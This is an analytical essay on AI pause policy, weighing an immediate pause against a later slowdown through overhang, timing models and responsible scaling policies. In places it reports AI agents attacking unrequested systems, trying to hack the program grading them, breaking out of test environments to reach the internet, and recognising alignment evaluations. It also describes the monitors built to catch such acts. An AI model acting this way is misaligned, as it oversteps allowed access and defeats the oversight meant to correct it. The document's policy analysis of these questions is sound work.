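# Slowing AI development near dangerous capabilities instead of pausing now

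## Three views on when AI development should slow

Many people who build AI, and many who study its risks, think that sufficiently advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use such a system to make a biological weapon, or the system might pursue aims that nobody intended or could correct. They disagree about when developers should slow down. Some want a halt as soon as possible. Others would let development continue for now and slow or stop it only when models approach dangerous capabilities. A third group, including the current US president, opposes any deliberate slowdown, and many in this group doubt the danger.

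The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the amount of computation used in training ("compute") is a rough guide to how powerful a model will be. Some proposals therefore set a limit on compute. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarises a 2023 debate whose participants mostly had in mind a ban on models that took more compute to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A capability threshold is instead based on what a model can do, such as give real help in making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer must strengthen safeguards or halt.

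An immediate pause starts as soon as possible, regardless of test results for current models. A later slowdown means slowing or halting development only near dangerous capabilities. Its most definite form is a conditional pause, in which developers or governments agree in advance to halt when a stated test result or level of risk is reached.

Every side also argues about overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a pause. Suppose companies stop training larger models for a year while chipmakers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the year ends, companies can use all of those gains at once, and capabilities may jump instead of rising gradually.

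### An immediate pause

The best-known call for an immediate pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It drew more than 30,000 signatures in its first year, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and governments were asked to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said they were not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already on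 the market.

Supporters of an immediate pause disagree about how long it should last. The six months proposed in the letter was a compromise. Alexander reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to defend a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. They had signed to support various stronger positions. Holly Elmore, who leads protests for a pause, told Alexander that campaigners like her mostly want a long one, lasting until alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) succeeds or effective regulation exists.

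Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a version of the idea before the US Congress in September 2026, with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders described it as legislation "to immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The Act would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in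 prison. The Act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

One part of the Act makes it harder to distinguish pausing now from pausing later. It would outlaw any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), were a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Another of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. As written, these are capability thresholds, which supporters of a later slowdown favour.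 But Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, pointed out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research, so the ban would reach systems already in use. The sponsors may not object to that, and if models have already crossed the threshold, halting there means pausing now.

### No deliberate slowdown

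The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposed the Act on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) argued, in a statement from its president Daniel Castro, that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Castro wrote that those benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that safety research and testing should continue alongside the development of stronger systems. He added that China would not stop because the United States did, so a ban would give China an advantage without reducing the underlying risks.

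President Donald Trump puts the competition first. On 13 September 2026, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "we can put guardrails", but that the people raising the subject were "bringing up things that won't happen". In June, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If Sacks is right, a six-month pause by the United States alone could use up most of that lead.

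The appeal to benefits counts against any delay, and more strongly against longer ones. The appeal to China counts against slowing alone at any time, so it applies equally to a later slowdown and an immediate pause. But someone who merely thinks the dangers are speculative could still accept a pause that begins only when a dangerous capability appears, since it would do little harm if none ever did.

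Some people who oppose a pause still think AI is dangerous. In the debate Alexander summarised, Nora Belrose thought alignment research was going fairly well and that a pause would set it back.

### A later slowdown

In February 2023, a month before the open letter, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described how it meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Alexander counted OpenAI among the labs that had promised to slow down when the time was right, but the document's wording is less firm than a promise.

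For the near term OpenAI argued for releasing models. It planned to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each, on the view that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one. People and institutions could adapt while the stakes were low, and the company would run into fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. Restraint comes later in the text, and the company hedged it each time:

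- "At some point" the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.
- "At some point, it may be important" to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.
- Coordination among AGI developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". OpenAI wrote this about AI that could accelerate its own progress. It thought a slower transition easier to make safe, and added that society might need time to adapt even if the technical problems did not require a slowdown.

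OpenAI did not say what would count as a critical juncture. It named no test result that would trigger the slowdown, no date, and nobody with the authority to call or enforce it. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run but proposed none. A limit on the growth of compute is also much weaker than a halt, since models could keep growing, but more slowly.

OpenAI rejected stopping AGI development "forever", but it did not argue against an immediate pause. It also reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Others use that premise to argue for delaying a pause, but OpenAI concluded only that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, with safety progress increasing relative to capability progress. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter, quoted OpenAI's sentence about independent review and compute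 growth and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It then called for a halt to the largest training runs, which was more than OpenAI had suggested.

In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took up the question that OpenAI had not addressed. He began *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He estimated a 10 to 90 per cent chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on roughly the current path.

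"If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. His ideal was a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI capabilities, on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and on algorithmic advances that would contribute significantly to more capable models. This went well beyond a six-month halt to large training runs. The pause would lift once it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible catastrophic risk, and resume before anyone went past that point. He thought it plausible that this sequence of pauses and small advances should take decades.

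But it was not up to him, and he feared that campaigning for a pause now might produce a "partial pause" instead. He described four:

- Some countries pause by law and others do not, and many researchers leave to continue the work elsewhere.
- Governments temporarily ban large training runs but leave hardware, algorithms and improvements to existing models alone. When the ban ends, or a new method slips past it, progress is far faster than it would otherwise have been and the international race is more intense.
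- Regulators write rules so weak or so full of loopholes that compliance depends on honour. The people most worried about the risks drop out of AI development, and the less worried race ahead.
- Governments pass no regulation, or aim it at the wrong thing (deploying models, say, and not training them), and the cautious drop out all the same.

He thought some incomplete pauses could be good. He called it "probably a good thing" if the US Congress passed a moratorium on training runs above the level of the day's best models, with broad public support and the implicit aim of lasting until scientists could convincingly bound the risks. He held this view even if the moratorium began with weak enforcement at home, no progress on enforcement abroad and no limits on hardware, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He thought it would be bad to pause by executive order,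 with spotty enforcement and a good chance that the next administration would overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

In practice, Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company publicly ties further development or release to safeguards that match its models' capabilities. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky saw such commitments as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept. Some thought the dangers far-fetched, some expected safety work to keep up with the help of more advanced models, and some thought the risk small enough that staying ahead of other countries mattered more. He thought these people would not join a coalition for an immediate pause but might agree that certain conditions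 would justify one, and that a wider consensus could lead to better regulation. He cautioned against mistaking the compromise for a solution, writing that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

### Two reasons for waiting

There are two quite different reasons to prefer a later slowdown. People often confuse them, which makes it easy to group Karnofsky with others who may not share his reason.

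One view is that a later slowdown is better in itself. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". Its main benefit is time for alignment research, which on this view goes better with more advanced models to experiment on, so the pause should come just before dangerous AI. It should last about as long as the leading developers' head start. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. People call this "burning a lead", meaning that a leading developer uses its head start for safety work without falling behind. Anyone who accepts this argument should choose not to stop AI today, even if they could.

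The other reason to support a later slowdown is that advocates cannot win anything stronger. Karnofsky backed conditional pauses for this reason. He would have stopped AI development if he had the power, because he thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models and that it was hard to rule out catastrophic risk from even a modest increase in scale.

These two reasons have to be judged on different evidence. The first depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether anyone can recognise the last safe moment. The second depends on politics, and no longer applies if a pause that governments would enforce gains enough support. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader argued that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that the support would survive a pause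 on hardware, which could mean effectively dismantling companies such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

The events of September 2026 fit the second reader's doubts better, since the Sanders–Casar bill has little chance of passing. They also raise doubts about the compromise. Karnofsky hoped that conditional pauses would win over people who prioritized staying ahead of other countries, but the US president, who has that priority, dismissed even the milder slowdown that the companies themselves were asking for.

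## Whether a later slowdown buys more safety than an immediate pause

Supporters of a later slowdown argue that a month of delay would do more for safety later than it would now, mainly because researchers could learn more about safety from next year's models than from today's. They also worry that capabilities will jump when a pause ends, and that people who pause too early will be unwilling to pause again.

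### What researchers can learn from stronger models

Nora Belrose (2023) claimed in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would disrupt the feedback loops alignment research relies on. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. During a pause, Belrose argued, researchers would be confined to models "which we can already align pretty well" and would run out of new failures to learn from. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on. They mostly did theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, which in Belrose's view achieved very little.

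The history is weaker evidence than it looks. A pause in 2023 would still have left researchers with GPT-4, which was only a few months old. The failure of early theory also doesn't show that later practical work was succeeding, since training a chatbot to be helpful and polite may not change what a much more capable system would pursue. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, but its successors have been less reassuring. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. But this also supports Belrose's main point, because nobody could have studied a swarm like that using GPT-4.

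Some people in the 2023 debate wanted a conditional pause for related reasons. Companies and governments would learn about misuse, which is hard to predict, by seeing stronger models in use. A rule that applied only to dangerous models would also attract more support, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. However, developers could overshoot and build something dangerous before they stop. Setting a low capability threshold for the pause would reduce this risk, because a model would reach it well before it could cause a catastrophe. But a lower threshold would also leave researchers with weaker models during the pause, which would reduce the advantage over pausing now.

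The campaign group PauseAI accepts that researchers may need to learn from bigger systems. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it proposes letting regulators approve particular training runs if developers can assure their safety. That would help, but developers would have to show that a model was safe before they could study it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still maintained that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called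 current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

If Amodei is right that current models give researchers an almost endless supply of things to learn, the research argument no longer gives much reason to wait. Researchers do not need a stronger model to keep them busy, and each stronger model brings the danger closer. Amodei still prefers pacing to a halt, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier progress while training continues. His other reasons include the medical benefits of AI and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian governments. Next year's models may teach researchers even more, but someone could say that every year, and by 2028 today's models may also seem too primitive. Anyone who uses the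 research argument to justify more waiting should be able to name an important experiment for which today's models are too weak.

I also doubt his account of 2023, when he was running one of the companies that a pause would have stopped. He says that slowing down now would give society more time to debate how to use AI. Nobody needed stronger models in 2023 to hold that debate, set up inspections or start negotiations between governments.

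### Overhang

Belrose's other main objection was overhang. Most proposals in 2023 would have paused model training but not chip research, which Belrose thought governments would find much harder to stop because the same chips have many other commercial and scientific uses. If chips kept improving during a pause, capabilities might rise too fast when it ended for anyone to notice and correct misbehaviour. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such sudden rises. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky included a similar case among the "partial pauses" he feared.

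The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. Under that assumption, the same money buys $2^{t/2.5}$ times as much computing after a pause of $t$ years, which is about 1.3 times as much after one year and 16 times as much after ten. Of these two increases, only the one-year increase is small compared with how much more computing developers have usually used from one generation of models to the next.

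Better algorithms also get the same result from less computing. If, for illustration, they halve the computing needed every year, multiplying the gains from chips and algorithms gives a total gain of $2^{t/2.5} \times 2^{t}$ after $t$ years. The table shows this increase in effective computing for the same money.

| What improves during the pause | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
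| Chips only | 1.3 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Algorithms only | 2 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Chips and algorithms | 2.6 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| Neither | no change | no change | no change |

The ten-year figures for algorithms are probably too high, since researchers find many improvements by testing them on large models, and a pause would make that harder. Still, the table shows that the effect of a pause depends on what it covers. If governments freeze chip production as well as training, they remove the hardware gain but not the algorithmic one. Stopping only the design of new chips would do less, because factories would keep making chips with existing designs and a rich developer could buy more of them.

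PauseAI wants to halt relevant improvements in both chips and algorithms, though it concedes that algorithms are harder to police because software is harder to trace. It also rejects a fixed end date. Development would resume only when people knew how to build safe AI, so a jump in capabilities at that point should be less dangerous. But if governments end the pause before then, they release all the improvements that have accumulated. Lifting the pause in stages would soften the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

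There is little historical evidence that overhangs of this kind happen. AI Impacts looked for precedents in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* and found no clear one. It also suggested that AI might be an exception because its bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper even if no one is training frontier models. In many other technologies, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so little builds up when that research stops.

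A later pause can build up an overhang in the same way as an immediate one. The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast chips and algorithms improve, so the starting date matters only if those speeds change. In 2023 some supporters of a conditional pause expected progress to be slower by the time one was needed. Amodei reports that AI has instead been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

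Suppose a later pause stops companies from training larger models but lets them use existing ones for research, and those models find ways to halve the computing needed for a given capability every three months. After one year, better algorithms alone would make the same amount of computing go 16 times as far, and better chips would raise that to about 21 times. That is more than the gain from Belrose's ten years of chip improvement. To avoid a large overhang, a later pause would have to be very short or restrict AI research done by AI.

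### Saving or building the will to pause

If companies and governments will only agree to stop once, and only for a few months, they should save the pause for when it does the most good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. The first is that it comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they are less willing to pause again when it would help.

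Other supporters of waiting assume that as evidence that models are dangerous becomes clearer, more people will accept a pause, and it can last longer. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for saving support for later. If new evidence will make more people willing to pause anyway, an early pause would do little to limit a later one unless it turns people against the whole idea.

Some people who want to pause now think that doing so would make a later pause easier. Many potential supporters hold back because they believe that nobody can stop AI, and one successful pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind things a later pause could use, such as inspectors, systems for tracking chips and agreements between governments. Officials would have had some practice before an emergency, when even a short delay between deciding to stop and stopping could be dangerous.

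The Covid-19 pandemic is mixed evidence for this argument. Governments learned a lot about making vaccines quickly, but lockdowns left many people hostile to further lockdowns. An AI pause would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, so the backlash might be smaller. Governments could also set up much of what a pause requires without pausing now, and that seems worth doing whether one favors an immediate pause or a later slowdown.

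The closest thing to a trial run came in 2026, when AI companies temporarily slowed some of their work after agents had broken into other systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system triggers an automatic pause. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These slowdowns did produce lasting tools for interrupting a running model, but halting the training of stronger models across several companies is much harder.

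Bostrom also worries that unheeded warnings discredit the people who give them. The 2023 open letter is a partial test of that. The leading labs did not pause and no catastrophe followed, yet three and a half years later the heads of several of them were asking for a slowdown. So the unheeded letter did not discredit the idea of slowing down. Nobody knows whether people would still support it after a real pause that cost them money and seemed to achieve nothing.

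### Bostrom's timing model

In the main part of his paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how long to wait before launching superintelligence. His basic model maximises the expected remaining years of life of everyone alive today. It gives no weight to people not yet born, so it counts human extinction only as the deaths of the present population.

Without superintelligence, people in the model have 40 years left on average, which means a yearly risk of death of $m_0 = 1/40$. If its launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's risk to that of a healthy 20-year-old, $m_1 = 1/1400$, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching now gives people more years on average than never launching, as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

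Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls by a fixed fraction $g$ each year, so that after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-rt}$, where $r = -\ln(1-g)$. Expected remaining life is then

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, allowing for the chance of dying during the wait and the chance that the launch fails. The best time to launch is

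$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately, if this gives a negative number. Roughly speaking, it pays to wait as long as another year of research removes more risk than people face from ordinary causes of death in that year, which is about 2.5 per cent.

Suppose launching an AI now carries a 50 per cent risk of killing everybody. If research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

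So far the model treats superintelligence as ready to launch today. A more elaborate version separates the years before AGI from the time after developers have a system they could deploy. Before AGI, research reduces the risk by 5 or 10 per cent a year. Afterwards, researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, so Bostrom assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent a year for one more year, before progress slows again.

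The model's answer depends largely on those rates. At those rates, the risk falls by almost half in the 1.3 years after AGI arrives, but would fall by only about 6 or 13 per cent over the same length of time earlier. This helps explain why the best policy in the model often includes a pause just after AGI, and why so many of these pauses last exactly 1.3 years. In many scenarios, the best policy even includes speeding up before AGI to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He gives sensible reasons for expecting research to go faster after AGI, but he has no measurements of how much faster.

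Two other features of Bostrom's model favour pausing later. The decision-maker can shorten the period before AGI but cannot extend it beyond its default length, so the elaborate version never compares a later pause with an immediate one. The model also assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so developers can safely study a finished AGI for as long as they like. That assumption is hard to accept given the agents that attacked outside systems in 2026. Bostrom does consider a rise in death rates once AGI is near, which in his model is a reason to launch sooner, but if the system under study were the source of the danger, the rise would be a reason to delay building it.

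The best time to launch also depends on how much people value future years, particularly when safety research is slow. In the earlier example of a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting future years at 3 per cent annually changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

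The choice to count only living people probably matters most. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told a different critic that he would not argue that this stance was correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible, complex view. He left the interests of future generations for later work.

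Suppose that what matters is humanity's survival, and that causes other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year until a successful launch removes that risk. As a rough calculation, using that figure in Bostrom's formula in place of the individual death rate, with an initial launch risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 38. The risk at launch is then about 1 per cent instead of 19. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper that did count humanity's future, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

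Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Despite this disclaimer, Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, which puts him among the older people who, on Bostrom's account, should generally prefer an earlier launch.

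## Whether anyone can tell when to stop

A later slowdown works only if a warning sign appears while models are still safe, and the people in charge believe it and act before they build something dangerous. An immediate pause does not depend on recognizing a warning sign in time.

Scott Alexander raised the objection in a 2023 essay about OpenAI's plan to slow down at "critical junctures". He compared OpenAI to an oil company that pledges to act on climate change once it becomes serious. Such a pledge lets a company that profits from waiting decide what counts as serious. The comparison is a little unfair, since burning oil does damage from the start, while a weak model may do no lasting harm except to bring stronger models closer. A developer that waited and then stopped in time might have lost little. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that nobody can stop at a precise second. A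 surgical pause leaves less room for error the closer it starts to dangerous AI.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose capability doubles every $D$ months, and it takes $L$ months to detect a warning sign, decide what to do and actually stop. Development continues in the meantime, so capability grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

and the trigger has to sit at least that far below the dangerous level. If $D$ is 4 and $L$ is 6, the factor is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. These figures are only illustrative. With them, a company that set its trigger at half the dangerous level would reach that level after four months, two months before it managed to stop.

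A doubling time of four months is at least plausible. To illustrate a doubling in the rate of progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a baseline year in which developers train with three times as much computing and better algorithms make it go three times as far. Effective computing then grows ninefold in a year, doubling about every 3.8 months. These figures are an example, not a measurement, and doubling effective computing need not double what a model can do.

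Recent evidence suggests that $D$ is shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

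These figures compare Anthropic's pace with its past pace. They do not give a doubling time, but if the pace doubles, $D$ halves. The table assumes that capability used to double every four months and that stopping takes six months.

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | How far below danger the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1.1 times | 3.6 months | 3.1 times |
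| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 4.3 times |
| 2 times | 2 months | 8 times |
| 2.9 times | 1.4 months | 20 times |

A trigger that allows enough time this year may therefore allow far too little next year, even if the company responds just as quickly. A company can shorten $L$ by halting first and investigating afterwards, but some of those halts will turn out to be unnecessary.

The calculation also assumes that people can measure capability and know roughly where the danger begins. Anthropic has found both difficult for biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger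 models are available before they finish.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

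### Anthropic's responsible scaling policy

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It set out capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need at each one. It grouped these safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". The lower levels were defined in detail, and the higher ones were left mostly blank until people knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic was to test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. If safeguards fell behind, the original policy required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

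Anthropic hoped these rules would also influence other companies and governments. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the test results to persuade them to act too. It expected some later safeguards to be impossible without government help, and hoped that by then the danger would be obvious enough for governments to provide it.

The first policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between a model and the next threshold. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, that buffer would last about ten months. But a model's effective computing power could grow fourfold between tests, so in the worst case only a 1.5-fold buffer would remain, which would last about two months. If progress became twice as fast, it would last about one month.

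In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how models were likely to improve, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The same revision added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had previously triggered stronger safeguards but would now prompt only further tests.

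After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, the month that version took effect, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did this even though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold.

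Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the company's promise to halt regardless of what rivals did. The main reason it gives is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

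The company also found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Because it could not show clearly that a model had crossed one, it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone.

If crossing a threshold means halting training, a company has a strong motive to conclude from ambiguous results that its model falls just short. Anthropic recognised a similar temptation to define the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it changed the commitments openly instead.

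In Version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It must publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Outside experts must review any risk report that covers models above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information.

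Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. First, if it clearly leads in building a model above that threshold, it will hold back as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead, which is close to a promise to use up its lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It will not necessarily delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is probably when delay would hurt it most. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

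Holden Karnofsky's position changed along with the policy. In 2023 he supported conditional pauses as a compromise, and in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment he developed them into "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay if they are not ready. By 2026 he was working at Anthropic, and he defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset that it moved away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that Anthropic's commitments had never been that binding. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

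The defence describes the old policy fairly, but it also means that the promise to halt was weaker than it appeared to anyone who relied on it. In 2023 Karnofsky already feared that cautious developers would drop out and leave the field to less cautious ones. Anthropic justified version 3.0 with the same worry about a company that halts alone at a dangerous threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else had released one first. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, was more sympathetic. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But GovAI shares the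 worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

Within six months of version 3.0, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after several of its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Two incidents that came to light in late July prompted Anthropic to pause training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

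*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that training of OpenAI's most powerful models was delayed in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. This may have been a separate delay or part of the same response.

These pauses show that companies in a close race can stop training for a few weeks, which many people would have doubted in 2023. However, both companies stopped because their models had acted against instructions in the real world, not because a preset threshold had been crossed. The harm was limited, so there was still time to respond. Waiting for incidents works only if the early ones are small, and a more capable model's first serious failure might be large or go unnoticed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed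 "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Later in 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether it had reached its own threshold for automated AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. In version 3.0 a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

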